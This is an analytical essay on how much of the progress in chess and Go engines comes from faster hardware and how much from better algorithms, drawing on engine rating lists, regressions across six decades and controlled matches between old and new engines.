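Chess programmers often say that doubling a program's speed adds 70 Elo points, a figure that Hippke calls "forum wisdom". Several good measurements come close to it. Houdini gained 68 points from its last doubling, and Stockfish averaged 73 over the three doublings in its developers' test. Kaufman's *Elo points gain from doubling time* uses the CCRL list, which rated seven versions of Komodo in both 32-bit and 64-bit form. The two forms played identically except that one ran about twice as fast, and the faster one was 71 points stronger on average. Unlike the self-play tests, this one used games against many other engines. At a tenth of the thinking time, the gap was about 90 points.

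One participant in that discussion was surprised that doubling the speed still added 70 points after engines had become 1,000 points stronger in twenty years. Schröder attributed this to better pruning, which he said had cut the extra work for each additional ply from a factor of three or four to between one and a half and two. Doubling the speed once added about half a ply and now adds more than one. If this is right, better algorithms kept faster hardware valuable.

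But the gain from a doubling varies, and 70 is only one value. In Schröder's *time odds matches*, going from 8 to 16 seconds per move added 24 points to Stockfish 14, 54 to Stockfish 11 and 112 to Fruit 2.1. In March 2026, Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the top chess engines gained almost nothing from a doubling. By then Laskos, in *Doubling of time control*, had given up on general rules, including any rating for perfect play. In a 2020 post, Laskos wrote that the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws, and that asking how large it is makes sense only once a tester has fixed all three.

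Assuming a constant rating gain per doubling of computation can cause enormous errors over large rating differences. At 70 points per doubling, a 1,000-point gain takes about 14 doublings, or about 20,000 times the computation. But Houdini, starting at 4,000 nodes per move, needs only about 25 times as many nodes to gain 1,000 points. The constant rate works well near the top of Houdini's tested range. Starting at 4 million nodes per move, a 200-point gain takes about seven times the computation, whether estimated from the constant rate or from Houdini's test results.

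Testers also have to measure the new program's lead and the old program's gain per doubling of compute in the same kind of games, because the estimated compute saving depends on the ratio between them. If draws halve both, the estimate stays the same. But if a tester measures the lead from unbalanced openings and the gain from balanced ones, the estimate can be far too large. Christiano's proposed matches avoid this problem because they measure the computation directly.

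## Rating lists and historical records

Researchers rely mostly on rating lists to measure how much stronger the best programs became from one decade to the next. Volunteers compile these lists by playing programs against each other. Tests that run one program at many speeds measure only how much it gains from extra computation.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF in Swedish) ran the oldest of the main lists from 1984 to the end of 2023. Two other large lists, CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament), began in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*.

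### How testers compile a list

SSDF explained its methods in a set of questions and answers from about 1995. Members played the games at home on their own computers, with two hours for each side's first 40 moves. The same time limit still applied in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020). Testers aimed for 20 games between each pair of programs. They matched new programs against some old opponents as well as current ones, because programmers sometimes prepared openings against their main competitors. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games. SSDF used Elo's formulas to calculate each program's rating from its opponents' average rating and its score against them.

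Each rating applied to a program running on a particular machine. Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium was rated at 2,440 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 50. A program's early ratings could be further off. Mephisto Polgar entered the list in 1989 with 2,057 points after 94 games, but after 1,693 games it had 1,973.

In 1993 and 1994, about half of the SSDF testers with PCs had a slower version of the 486 processor and half had a faster one, which was worth 35 to 40 rating points. SSDF chose to test the strongest programs on the faster machines. This choice is part of the reason good software and fast hardware appear together on the list.

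CCRL's testers use different computers, so they adjust the thinking time to compensate. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the standard for the main list as 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. Testers run Stockfish 10 to measure their own machines against that processor, and a computer that runs it twice as fast gets half the time. The correction is exact only for engines that speed up by the same factor as Stockfish 10, which predates Stockfish's adoption of neural network evaluation (NNUE). It doesn't work for engines that run on a graphics card, such as Leela Chess Zero.

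CEGT lists some engines several times with different numbers of processors, which isolates the effect of hardware because the program stays the same. In the November 2009 update (*CEGT*, 2009), Deep Shredder 12 had 3,075 points on four processors and 3,040 on two. In *CEGT* (2013), Jonny 6.00 had 2,913 points on four processors and 2,797 on one.

### Changes in the level of a list

Games between computers determine only the differences between ratings, so somebody has to choose the overall level. SSDF set it using several hundred games between computers and human players in serious tournaments, and revised it repeatedly. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page records cuts of 49 and 23 points in 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and 70 in 1989. In 2000, SSDF cut another 100 points because the top programs' ratings looked too high compared with human ratings.

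Comparing a leader's rating from before 1989 with one from after 2000 understates progress by more than three years at the usual rate, unless the comparison allows for 170 points of cuts to the ratings.

The other lists have had similar breaks. Grace found that all of CEGT's top engines lost around 200 points at the start of 2012, which suggests a change of method. CCRL's ratings also jumped towards the end of the period Grace studied, which Graham Banks of CCRL attributed to experiments with the rating method.

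SSDF noticed that the gap between the top and bottom of its rating list tended to shrink as testers played more games. The association didn't know why, but suspected a flaw in the Elo system. If it was right, the list understates how much programs have improved.

### The jump of 2008

Between 1985 and 2007, the top rating on the Swedish list rose fairly smoothly, by about 50 points a year. In 2008 it rose by 303. At the end of 2007 the leader was Rybka 2.3.1, with 2,935 points on a 1.2 GHz Athlon processor with 256 megabytes of memory. A year later it was Deep Rybka 3, with 3,238 points on a 2.4 GHz processor with four cores and two gigabytes of memory. AI Impacts measured the jump as about four years' progress at the earlier rate.

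The program and the machine both changed between the two ratings, so the ratings can't show how much each contributed. Separating their contributions would require a rating for Rybka 2.3.1 on the new machine or for Deep Rybka 3 on the old one.

Grace used two methods to separate the effects of hardware and software in SSDF's 303-point jump. The average program on the list gained 120 points when SSDF changed its machines, which leaves 183 points for the better program. CCRL and CEGT, which did not change their hardware at that time, also recorded large jumps when Rybka 3 arrived, but these were roughly 120 points smaller than SSDF's.

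But 120 points is an average, and Deep Rybka 3 may have gained more than that from the new machine. "Deep" in an engine's name meant that it could use several processors at once, and an engine that can't do this gains nothing from extra cores. On CEGT's list, Jonny was rated 116 points higher with four processors than with one. Grace also cites an estimate from chess forums that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points. SSDF switched from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system at the same time, which Grace estimates added about 30. These add up to 206 points, which would leave only 97 for better software.

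By these estimates, the new machine accounts for 40 to 68 per cent of the jump. The lower figure is more likely because it agrees with the other two lists. But someone with only the Swedish list couldn't have ruled out that the jump came entirely from hardware or entirely from software.

### Years on the same machine

After 2000, SSDF kept each generation of test machines for years. This makes the later part of its record much more useful, because any real gain in those years has to come from software. Here are the ratings of the year-end leaders from 2001 to 2021:

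| Period | Leader's machine | Top rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2,709 to 2,935 | 226 |
| 2007–2008 | Change to Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 2,935 to 3,238 | 303 |
| 2008–2016 | Q6600 | 3,238 to 3,366 | 128 |
| 2016–2017 | Change to Ryzen 1800X, eight cores, 3.6 GHz | 3,366 to 3,406 | 40 |
| 2017–2021 | Ryzen 1800X | 3,406 to 3,578 | 172 |

The top rating rose by a total of 869 points, 526 of them while the machine stayed the same. Even if hardware produced all of the gain in the two years when the machine changed, software accounts for 61 per cent of the total. If hardware produced only 120 points of the 2008 gain and all 40 points of the 2017 gain, software's share is 82 per cent.

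These percentages apply to a list whose computers were upgraded only twice in twenty years, so they probably overstate software's share of progress among programs that always ran on the latest machines.

The underlying ratings are also shaky. Deep Rybka 3's rating fell 11 points between 2008 and 2010, although neither the program nor the machine had changed. The slow progress after 2008 may partly reflect which engines the Swedish testers ran. *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4* (Hair, 2013) puts Houdini 3 at the top of CCRL's blitz list, nearly 100 points ahead of its closest rival, but no version of Houdini ever led the Swedish list at year-end.

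The 40-point gain in 2017 also looks too small. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives the engine Arasan 23.4 3,524 points on the Ryzen and 3,439 on the Q6600, a difference of 85. The Ryzen rating is based on only 160 games, so the true difference could easily be 40 points smaller or larger. But the 2017 leader was a newer version of Komodo running on the faster machine, and it still gained less than half as much.

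### Grace's estimate of one half

Grace's 2013 report estimated that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs by about one stone a year over three decades. Stones are a handicap in Go. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each amateur rank between the two players. In both games, Grace's evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the improvement.

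Go had no long-running list like the Swedish one, so Grace put the trend together from several sources. Until 2000, the winner of the annual Ing Cup for Go programs could play strong teenagers for a prize, starting with a large handicap. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years. Between 2009 and 2013, the program Zen improved by close to one rank a year on an online Go server. Programmers could use any computer on this server and tended to use more powerful ones for important tournaments, so these gains also combine software and hardware.

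The evidence for "half" is imprecise, and Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy. The report generally estimates software's contribution by subtracting a rough figure for hardware from total progress, so any error in the hardware figure changes the software figure by the same amount.

On the report's own numbers, faster processors could account for anywhere from zero to 70 per cent of the gains in chess, assuming that processor speed doubled every two years. At the forum estimate of 60 points per doubling, they added 30 points a year, or 60 per cent of the total. SSDF's estimate of 70 points per doubling raises the share to 70 per cent. But when Grace broke down the 120 points that the average program gained in 2008, the extra cores and the 64-bit system explained most of them, leaving only 0 to 30 for the doubling in processor speed. At that rate, faster processors added at most 15 points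 a year, or 30 per cent.

In Go, the programs that Grace cites gained about 100 rating points from each doubling of computation. The European Go Federation counts one amateur rank, or stone, as 100 points, so a doubling every two years would add half a stone a year, or half of the total improvement. But the clearest tests of this gain used a 9×9 board, while the ranks apply to the full 19×19 board.

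Across all six fields in the report, algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, or a third to a half of the total. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats that range "with low confidence".

### The lists in 2025 and 2026

Grace wrote when the top rating on the Swedish list was flat, and saw no further progress after the jump of 2008. As the table above shows, the rating began to climb again soon after Grace wrote. In May 2023, a version of Leela Chess Zero became the first program on the list to pass 3,600, though it had played only 297 games. SSDF stopped publishing the list at the end of that year.

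The CCRL lists are still updated and still scale thinking times to a processor from 2013, so new gains on them should come from software, except for the few engines that run on graphics cards. On the list for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, Torch v4 led with 4,090 points in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025). Stockfish 18 led with 4,103 in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), and by September 2026 Reckless 0.9.0 led with 4,101.

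The top rating rose by 11 points in about nine months. Over the same period Torch v4 fell by 9 points, and Stockfish 18 fell by 10 between the March and September updates, although neither program had changed. Gains at the top of this list are now about as small as the random drift in its ratings.

Other lists also show small gains. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's list from February, puts Stockfish 18 only three points ahead of Stockfish 17. Each rating has a margin of error of five points, and 73 per cent of their games were drawn. Pohl (2026) has tested development versions of Stockfish up to 5 December 2026, the best of which is 15 points ahead of Stockfish 19, the latest release. With gaps this small, a list can easily put engines in the wrong order. In the discussion *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), a user pointed out that CCRL's main list ranked the new Stockfish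 17 below a version from June 2023. A CCRL tester replied that there were still hundreds of games to run.

High draw rates may also hide some of the improvement in software.

The absolute level of an engine's rating now means very little. Stockfish 18 has 4,093 points on CCRL's Fischer random list, 3,829 on CCRL's list for another shuffled variant and 3,803 on SCCT's list. Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engine ratings have had no realistic link to human ratings since engines became superhuman.

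### A regression across six decades

Thompson and colleagues looked at a longer period than any list covers, from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. For the years up to 2006 they used games against humans. After that they used the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. They measured computing power by the number of positions a program examined per second, and fitted a straight line to 31 programs:

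Elo rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

A tenfold increase in computing power goes with 242 more rating points. The paper compares this with the 200 points that Deep Blue's designers expected from a tenfold increase when they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov. Variation in computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the paper attributes the other 12 per cent to all other factors, including algorithmic improvements that don't depend on computing power. The lowest estimates of the algorithms' share, about a tenth, come from this 12 per cent.

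The yearly figures give almost the same split. Chess programs used 38 per cent more computing power each year on average. The base-10 logarithm of 1.38 is 0.14, so the regression credits computing power with

0.14 × 242 = 34 Elo points a year

Programs gained 37.6 points a year in all, which leaves fewer than 4 for everything else.

For Go, Thompson and colleagues had useful data on computing power only from 1990 onwards. They based the ratings on games against humans, using the opponent's rank and the size of the handicap. The results for the two games look like this:

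| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the regression | 31 | 104 |
| Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of variation explained | 88% | 49% |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 95% |
| Elo points gained per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Elo points per year credited to computing power | 34 | 71 |

In Go, computing power explains 49 per cent of the variation in ratings but accounts for about 85 per cent of the yearly gain. The second figure is rough because the gain of 84 points a year also includes progress before 1990. The two figures differ so much because Go programs with similar computing power often had very different ratings. Ratings were typically about 400 points off the fitted line, compared with 180 in chess. Some of these gaps come from weak programs running on good machines, and some from ratings based on a handful of handicap games. The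 49 per cent therefore does not mean that algorithms produced half of the improvement in Go.

### Two trends that rise together

The main objection to this regression is that algorithms improved over the same years, so its estimate of the gains from hardware also includes the gains from software.

Suppose that computing power for chess had grown by exactly 38 per cent every year and chess ratings by exactly 37.6 points. The fitted line would then have a slope of 37.6/0.14, or 269 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and all of the progress would appear to come from computing power. The slope would be the same whatever the true cause was. If a tenfold increase in speed were really worth only 120 points, for example, faster computers would have added 17 points a year and better software the other 21.

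Thompson and colleagues found a slope of 242, with a standard error of 16. Any steady rise in both quantities would produce a similar slope, so this is weak evidence about how the gain divides between hardware and algorithms.

The usual remedy is to add the date to the regression, which then tests whether programs on unusually fast machines for their time were also unusually strong. Thompson and colleagues did something similar in the part of the study on oil exploration, where they removed the trend over time before measuring the effect of computing power. The chess data allow only a weak test. The date alone explains 88 per cent of the variation in computing power, so few programs ran on machines far from typical for their year.

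The exceptions could be misleading too, because programs didn't get fast machines at random. SSDF deliberately gave its faster PCs to the strongest programs. In Go, the team behind MoGo adopted Monte Carlo tree search and then, in 2008, ran the program on supercomputers. A regression would attribute all of MoGo's strength to the supercomputers, including the part that came from the new algorithm.

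Measuring computing power in positions per second adds another error, because a slower, more elaborate evaluation function looks like slower hardware.

### The case for a causal reading

Thompson and colleagues recognize that two rising trends can correlate without one causing the other, and they give several reasons to think that computing power is the cause. Their main argument is that engineers have already tested this by experiment. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Chess programmers do much the same when they double an engine's thinking time.

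The study also uses spending as evidence that faster hardware helped. Across its five fields, owners spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, and their costs rose even though computing was getting cheaper. If faster machines hadn't helped, the owners could have upgraded their computers while keeping costs flat or letting them fall. The study acknowledges that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, because spending on chess computers peaked with Deep Blue and then dropped.

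Both arguments support the widely accepted claim that faster computers make programs stronger. But they would be just as convincing if a tenfold increase in speed were worth 120 points instead of 242. Measuring the size of the effect requires running the same program at different computer speeds.

As a statistical check, an appendix to the paper compares changes in ratings with changes in computing power, so that a steady trend in both can't create a correlation. In Go, the slope is only slightly lower than when ratings are compared with computing power directly, falling from 246 to 209 points, with a standard error of 37. The result is solid, but the check can't separate the two effects in cases like MoGo, where the algorithm and the hardware improved together.

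In chess the slope falls from 242 to 93. At that rate, computing power would account for 13 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or about a third. But the standard error is 55, so the true slope could be anywhere from zero to 200. The estimate typically misses by nearly 1,800 points, about three-quarters of the total rise in ratings since 1957, which makes the chess result almost useless as a test. Thompson and colleagues add that the check is demanding, because it counts only immediate effects and programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware.

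The paper's conclusion credits computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it" with at least half of the improvement in every field, which is a broader claim than its regression table suggests. On that reading, the 88 per cent includes gains from software that programmers adapted to bigger computers, and the remaining 12 per cent covers only software progress unrelated to hardware.

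### Sutton's reading

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, is the best-known account of chess and Go as victories for computation, though it uses no statistics. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looks back on 70 years of AI research and argues that general methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, Deep Blue won through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning from self-play as well as search.

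Sutton's advice is about which algorithms to work on, not a claim that algorithms hardly mattered. Alpha-beta pruning, Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero's training method are all algorithms, and Sutton favours search and learning because they keep getting better as computers get faster. If credit for progress is divided among hardware, software and the interaction between them, the essay is mostly about the interaction.

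Chess fits this account less well than Go does. Nineteen years after Deep Blue's victory, Stockfish won the main computer championship with an evaluation function that people had designed and partly tuned by hand. Neural networks replaced such functions only later.

If Sutton is right, modern algorithms should have a much bigger advantage over old ones on today's computers than on 1990s computers. Rating lists can't test this well, because they include hardly any results for modern engines running on 1990s computers.

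## Old and new programs matched on controlled hardware

To fill that gap, testers slow a modern engine down to the speed of an old computer, or run an old engine on a modern one. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship, with the hardware and time limits of that event, and the version of Stockfish that won season 20 of TCEC, a leading engine competition. He wanted testers to avoid comparing a very expensive old machine with a cheap modern one, and to check the results against a third engine in case the two-engine matches were misleading.

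Michael Hippke had already slowed down Stockfish 8, and Christiano thought that work deserved a prize of about $1,000. To win the full $10,000, someone would also have to run old engines on new hardware, publish the raw data, control memory and endgame tables more carefully, and give critics a chance to respond. Hippke proposed testing an engine from 1997 and one from 2021, each on PCs from both years, and expected algorithms to account for about 70 per cent of the improvement, give or take 10.

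### Stockfish 8 at 1990s speeds

A hardware overhang is the gap between what existing computers could do with better algorithms and what they do now. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated the overhang in chess by finding how slow a computer could be while still running Stockfish 8 at Garry Kasparov's level, a rating of 2,850. Hippke ran about 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and several older engines, then converted the speeds into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a rough measure of processor speed.

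Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 at 100,000 MIPS and 2,850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. Deep Blue beat Kasparov three years later. Hippke put the hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* moved the date at which Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached that level in about 2006, so Hippke now put the overhang at about ten years at most. In the second post, Hippke recalls the first estimate as more like 15 years, but the first post gives it as just over ten.

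Hippke's main change was to stop using MIPS and look up how many nodes a second Stockfish searches on old processors. In benchmarks of Stockfish 9, a modern Ryzen processor searches about 47 nodes a second for each MIPS, but a 150 MHz Pentium searches only 20. Comparing the two by MIPS therefore makes the Pentium look more than twice as fast at chess as it is.

The date also depends on the thinking time. In Hippke's tests, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level of 2,850 at about 83,000 nodes per move. Hippke put the speed of a good PC at about 200,000 nodes a second in 2000 and 100 million in 2022, which extrapolates to 86,000 in 1997. With about one second per move, the engine would therefore reach Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC. But a classical tournament allows about three minutes per move, so 460 nodes a second would be enough, and Hippke cites 1,000 nodes a second for a 386 processor from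 1989. With three minutes per move, the overhang would be about 17 years.

Seventeen years is probably too long, since a 386 had far less memory than the test machine and a rating on an engine list isn't equivalent to Kasparov's. But the forum discussion *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* (2020) similarly estimates that Stockfish 11 on a 33 MHz 386 would compete with grandmasters rated 2,650 to 2,700 in long games, and that on a 75 MHz Pentium it would beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. Kaufman added that Komodo is stronger than Stockfish when both search fewer than about ten plies, so Stockfish may not be the best modern engine for the slowest machines.

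A more recent test, *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025), puts Stockfish 17.1 at about 2,900 when it searches only around 100 nodes a second. A 286, a processor from the early 1980s, might be fast enough for that, but it would have far too little memory for the engine's neural network. Training such a network also took more computation than anyone had in the 1980s.

In Hippke's 2020 tests, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 at 1990s speeds. So the overhang is smaller for algorithms that depend on newer kinds of hardware.

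### The 1995 championship

Christiano used Hippke's data to compare Fritz, the 1995 champion, with Stockfish 8. Stockfish 8 predates the NNUE neural network, so the comparison leaves out gains from training one.

Christiano estimated that a team could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation if it had modern algorithms, or for less than a thousandth of the cost if it had modern hardware. He concluded that software had improved several times less than hardware, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

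The difference is smaller on a logarithmic scale. The software saving, a factor of 50, is 1.7 powers of ten, and the hardware saving, a factor of 1,000, is 3. Software's share of the combined saving is 1.7/4.7, or 36 per cent. That is an upper limit, because Christiano put the hardware saving at well over 1,000.

These factors apply to reaching the playing strength of 1995 programs. Christiano thought software looked far more important for reaching the strength of 2015 programs, because the old algorithms basically can't get there with any amount of computation.

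Christiano added that the software factor would be much more extreme with Deep Blue instead of Fritz. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 positions to play at Kasparov's level, roughly 430,000 times fewer. But Deep Blue used purpose-built chips to examine positions, and IBM paid for far more computing power than any ordinary chess program had. Most of the difference between 50 and 430,000 therefore comes from using Deep Blue rather than Fritz for the comparison.

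### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) addresses the other half of Christiano's proposal. The smaller of its two tests used versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. A good desktop processor searched 10 million nodes a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, about eight times as many.

Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, with a range of 30 to 35. It gained 189 points from eight times as much computation, which is the increase the newer processor provides.

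Hippke compared those 189 points with two estimates of the gap between the versions. The gap was 379 points on the CCRL rating list, so the faster processor closed half of it. The gap was 631 points in the Stockfish team's tests, so the processor closed 30 per cent of it. Hippke therefore attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the progress to hardware and the rest to algorithms.

The team's figure is larger because it comes from matches between versions of the same program, while CCRL plays each version against many different engines. Two versions of Stockfish judge most positions alike, so a small improvement probably decides more games between them than against an unrelated opponent. Christiano asked for a third engine partly because of this self-play inflation.

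Hippke's own games suggest that 631 is too high for this calculation. If a factor of eight (three doublings) is worth 189 points, a factor of 32 (five doublings) is worth about 315 at the same rate, which should be enough to close the gap.

There is also a mistake in how Hippke divided the credit. Both 379 and 631 are gaps between the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure software alone. Total progress is the software gap plus the 189 points from the faster processor:

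| Source of the software gap | Software | Hardware | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippke's games, estimated | 315 | 189 | 62% |
| CCRL | 379 | 189 | 67% |
| Stockfish team's tests | 631 | 189 | 77% |

So this experiment gives algorithms between about 60 and 80 per cent of the credit for these eight years, more than Hippke claimed.

Hippke also slowed Stockfish 13 down until it was level with Stockfish 3 at 10 million nodes per move. This happened at 375,000 nodes, a factor of about 27. With only ten games, the result is very rough, but it is close to the factor of 32 from speeding up the older version. If adaptation to hardware had been important over these eight years, speeding up the older version should have given a much larger factor than slowing down the newer one.

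### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

Hippke had first tried to go back further, to the 1997 version of Fritz, but versions from before 2001 don't work with today's match software. Stefan Pohl, who runs one of the engine rating lists, suggested Rebel 6 instead. Rebel was among the strongest engines from 1980 to 2005, and its programmer, Ed Schröder, had adapted it to the modern standard.

Stockfish won all 1,000 games of the first overnight run, which shows that it is much stronger, but not by how much. Hippke could have slowed Stockfish down, but that would have been a different experiment.

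For the second attempt, Hippke rented a cloud server that could play 18 games at once. Each engine had one processor thread, 128 megabytes of memory, and no opening book or endgame tables. In 1,911 games, Rebel won none and drew 18, all with the white pieces. Hippke calculated a gap of 941 points, with an error of 63.

CCRL rated Stockfish 13 at 3,630, so Rebel's rating on the modern machine would be 3,630 − 941, or 2,689. On a 90 MHz Pentium, the Swedish list had given it 2,415. These ratings fill three of the four cells in the table:

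| | 90 MHz Pentium | Modern processor |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish 13 | about 3,070 (estimated) | 3,630 |

Modern hardware adds 274 points to Rebel, and replacing Rebel with Stockfish then adds 941. Hippke therefore credited computation with 23 per cent of the 1,215-point gain and algorithms with 77 per cent. The highest estimates of the algorithms' share come from this calculation, but the split holds only if the hardware change is counted first.

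For the other order, the fourth cell is needed, and it has to come from tests of slowed engines. Hippke assumed that Rebel searched about 90,000 nodes per move on the Pentium. There are three ways to estimate how well Stockfish 13 would play at that speed:

- Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 2,870 at 90,000 nodes per move. This is probably too low for Stockfish 13, which is a stronger engine.
- Hippke found that Stockfish 13 with 20,000 nodes per move was about as strong as Rebel with 16 million, which puts it near 2,690. Going from 20,000 to 90,000 nodes adds about 370 points to Stockfish 8 and 400 to Houdini 3. This gives a rating of 3,060 to 3,090.
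- Stockfish 8 loses about 430 points when it slows from 17.5 million nodes per move, Hippke's figure for the modern games, to 90,000. Subtracting these from 3,630 gives 3,200.

The middle estimate is about 3,070, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2,870 to 3,200. The two orders then divide the gain like this:

| What changes first | Hardware | Software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
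| Hardware | 274 | 941 | 77% |
| Software | 560 (430 to 760) | 655 (455 to 785) | 54% (37 to 65%) |

Software's share, averaged over the two orders, is about 66 per cent. On a real Pentium, the result would probably be toward the lower end of the range in the second row, because Stockfish 13 uses a neural network that runs fast only on processors with modern instructions. The estimate assumes that Stockfish could search as many nodes on the Pentium as Rebel did.

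Hippke noticed that hardware explained about 50 per cent of progress in the Stockfish test but only 23 per cent in the Rebel test. Most of this difference arises because the two percentages come from different calculations. If the Stockfish share is based on total progress, as the Rebel share is, it is 23 to 38 per cent. Hippke had suggested that the difference reflected diminishing returns, with each further increase in computation adding less over a longer period and leaving a larger share to algorithms.

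### How much of Rebel's deficit was adaptation?

On modern hardware, Rebel needed 16 million nodes per move to match Stockfish 13 at 20,000, a factor of 800. To match Rebel's strength on the Pentium, where Rebel searched 90,000 nodes per move, the data from slowed engines suggest that Stockfish 13 would need about 9,000, a tenth as many.

In Christiano's terms, better software accounts for a factor of 10 and adaptation to hardware for a factor of at least 80, since Rebel is 941 points behind even with modern hardware. The eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 did not show this pattern, but both versions were written for fast machines.

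Stockfish 8 also gains more from fast hardware than Rebel. Going from 90,000 to 17.5 million nodes per move adds about 430 points to Stockfish 8 and 274 to Rebel.

The increase from 90,000 to 17.5 million is a factor of about 200, or 2.3 powers of ten, so Rebel gained roughly 120 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Thompson and colleagues estimated a gain of 242 points in their regression. If Rebel is typical, about half of that gain came from software improvements over the same years.

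### Doubts about the Rebel result

The factor of 200 may be much too high. SSDF's time limit gave Rebel about three minutes per move, so 90,000 nodes per move would mean only 500 nodes a second. Stockfish 8 searches 6,200 a second on a slower, 75 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 9 searches 5,600 on a 150 MHz one. Scaled to 90 MHz, these speeds give 0.6 to 1.3 million nodes in three minutes.

If Rebel was about as fast, it had only 13 to 29 times as much computation in the modern games. It would then have gained 190 to 250 points per tenfold increase in computation, about the same as the regression's 242. The factor for better software would rise from 10 to between 70 and 150, and the factor for adaptation would fall to between 5 and 12.

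It would also mean that Hippke's test left out much of the benefit of modern hardware. The new processor was about 200 times faster, but Rebel had far less time per move than in the Swedish games. With three minutes per move on both machines, hardware's share would be larger than 23 per cent.

The thinking time is unclear. Hippke reports a limit of 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move, an average of 2.1 seconds per move. At the server's speed of 1.5 million nodes a second, this is about 3 million nodes per move, not 17.5 million. With so little time, Stockfish 13 would play somewhat below its CCRL rating of 3,630, and the estimate for Rebel would fall too.

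Rebel's 274-point gain also depends on ratings from two different lists. The 2,415 comes from the Swedish list of December 1996, before SSDF cut its ratings by 100 points, and the 3,630 comes from CCRL. With the cut applied, Rebel's old rating would be 2,315, which would raise its gain to 374 points and hardware's share to 28 per cent. Nobody has measured how the Swedish and CCRL scales compare for engines of this period.

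The 941-point gap is more reliable, but it depends on just 18 draws, and six more would have narrowed it by about 50 points. Berg found that engines with a large lead score better than the Elo formula predicts, so the gap may be too wide and Rebel's modern rating too low.

Rebel and Stockfish 13 both had 128 megabytes of memory, which Hippke says was possible on PCs of the early 1990s but not common. He thought memory made a difference of only a few Elo points, but the Stockfish developers' tests with a very small transposition table suggest the difference is larger. The largest endgame tables, which fill 140 terabytes, would have added about 50 points.

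All the games were fast, at about a minute for Rebel and 30 seconds or less for the two versions of Stockfish. Hippke assumed that the results would also hold for longer games and invited others to check.

### Other matches across the years

Other testers had run similar matches before Christiano's offer. In *Some fun with Komodo 8*, Laskos and bob compare Komodo 8, from 2014, with Shredder 6, one of the top engines on the Swedish list in 2002. With equal time, Komodo scored 99.5 out of 100. But when both engines searched exactly ten plies, Shredder won 41 games and lost 37.

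Komodo needed an average of 64,000 nodes to search ten plies, and Shredder needed 2.3 million, about 36 times as many. A ply was therefore worth about the same to both engines, and Komodo's advantage came from pruning the tree much harder. Laskos estimated that Shredder also took twice as long per node and would need about 80 times as much time to match Komodo. In the 100 games at equal time, however, Shredder searched only about a fifth more slowly, which gives a factor of 44. Differences in how two programs count or process nodes can change the estimate by this much.

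After hearing a grandmaster and another strong player attribute all recent progress to faster computers, the chess journalist Albert Silver set up a match, reported in *Komodo 8* (2014). He ran the Komodo 8 engine on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 program, on a desktop computer that ran Komodo 50 times faster than the phone did. The phone won 5–1. The match had only six games because Silver had to enter every move by hand, and the article appeared on the site of a company that sells Komodo. Still, that score would be very unlikely if software had hardly improved.

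In a 2025 discussion, *The future of computer chess*, Zhukov and syzygy describe a more extreme match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and an April 2020 version of Stockfish that did not yet use a neural network. Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time and still lost heavily.

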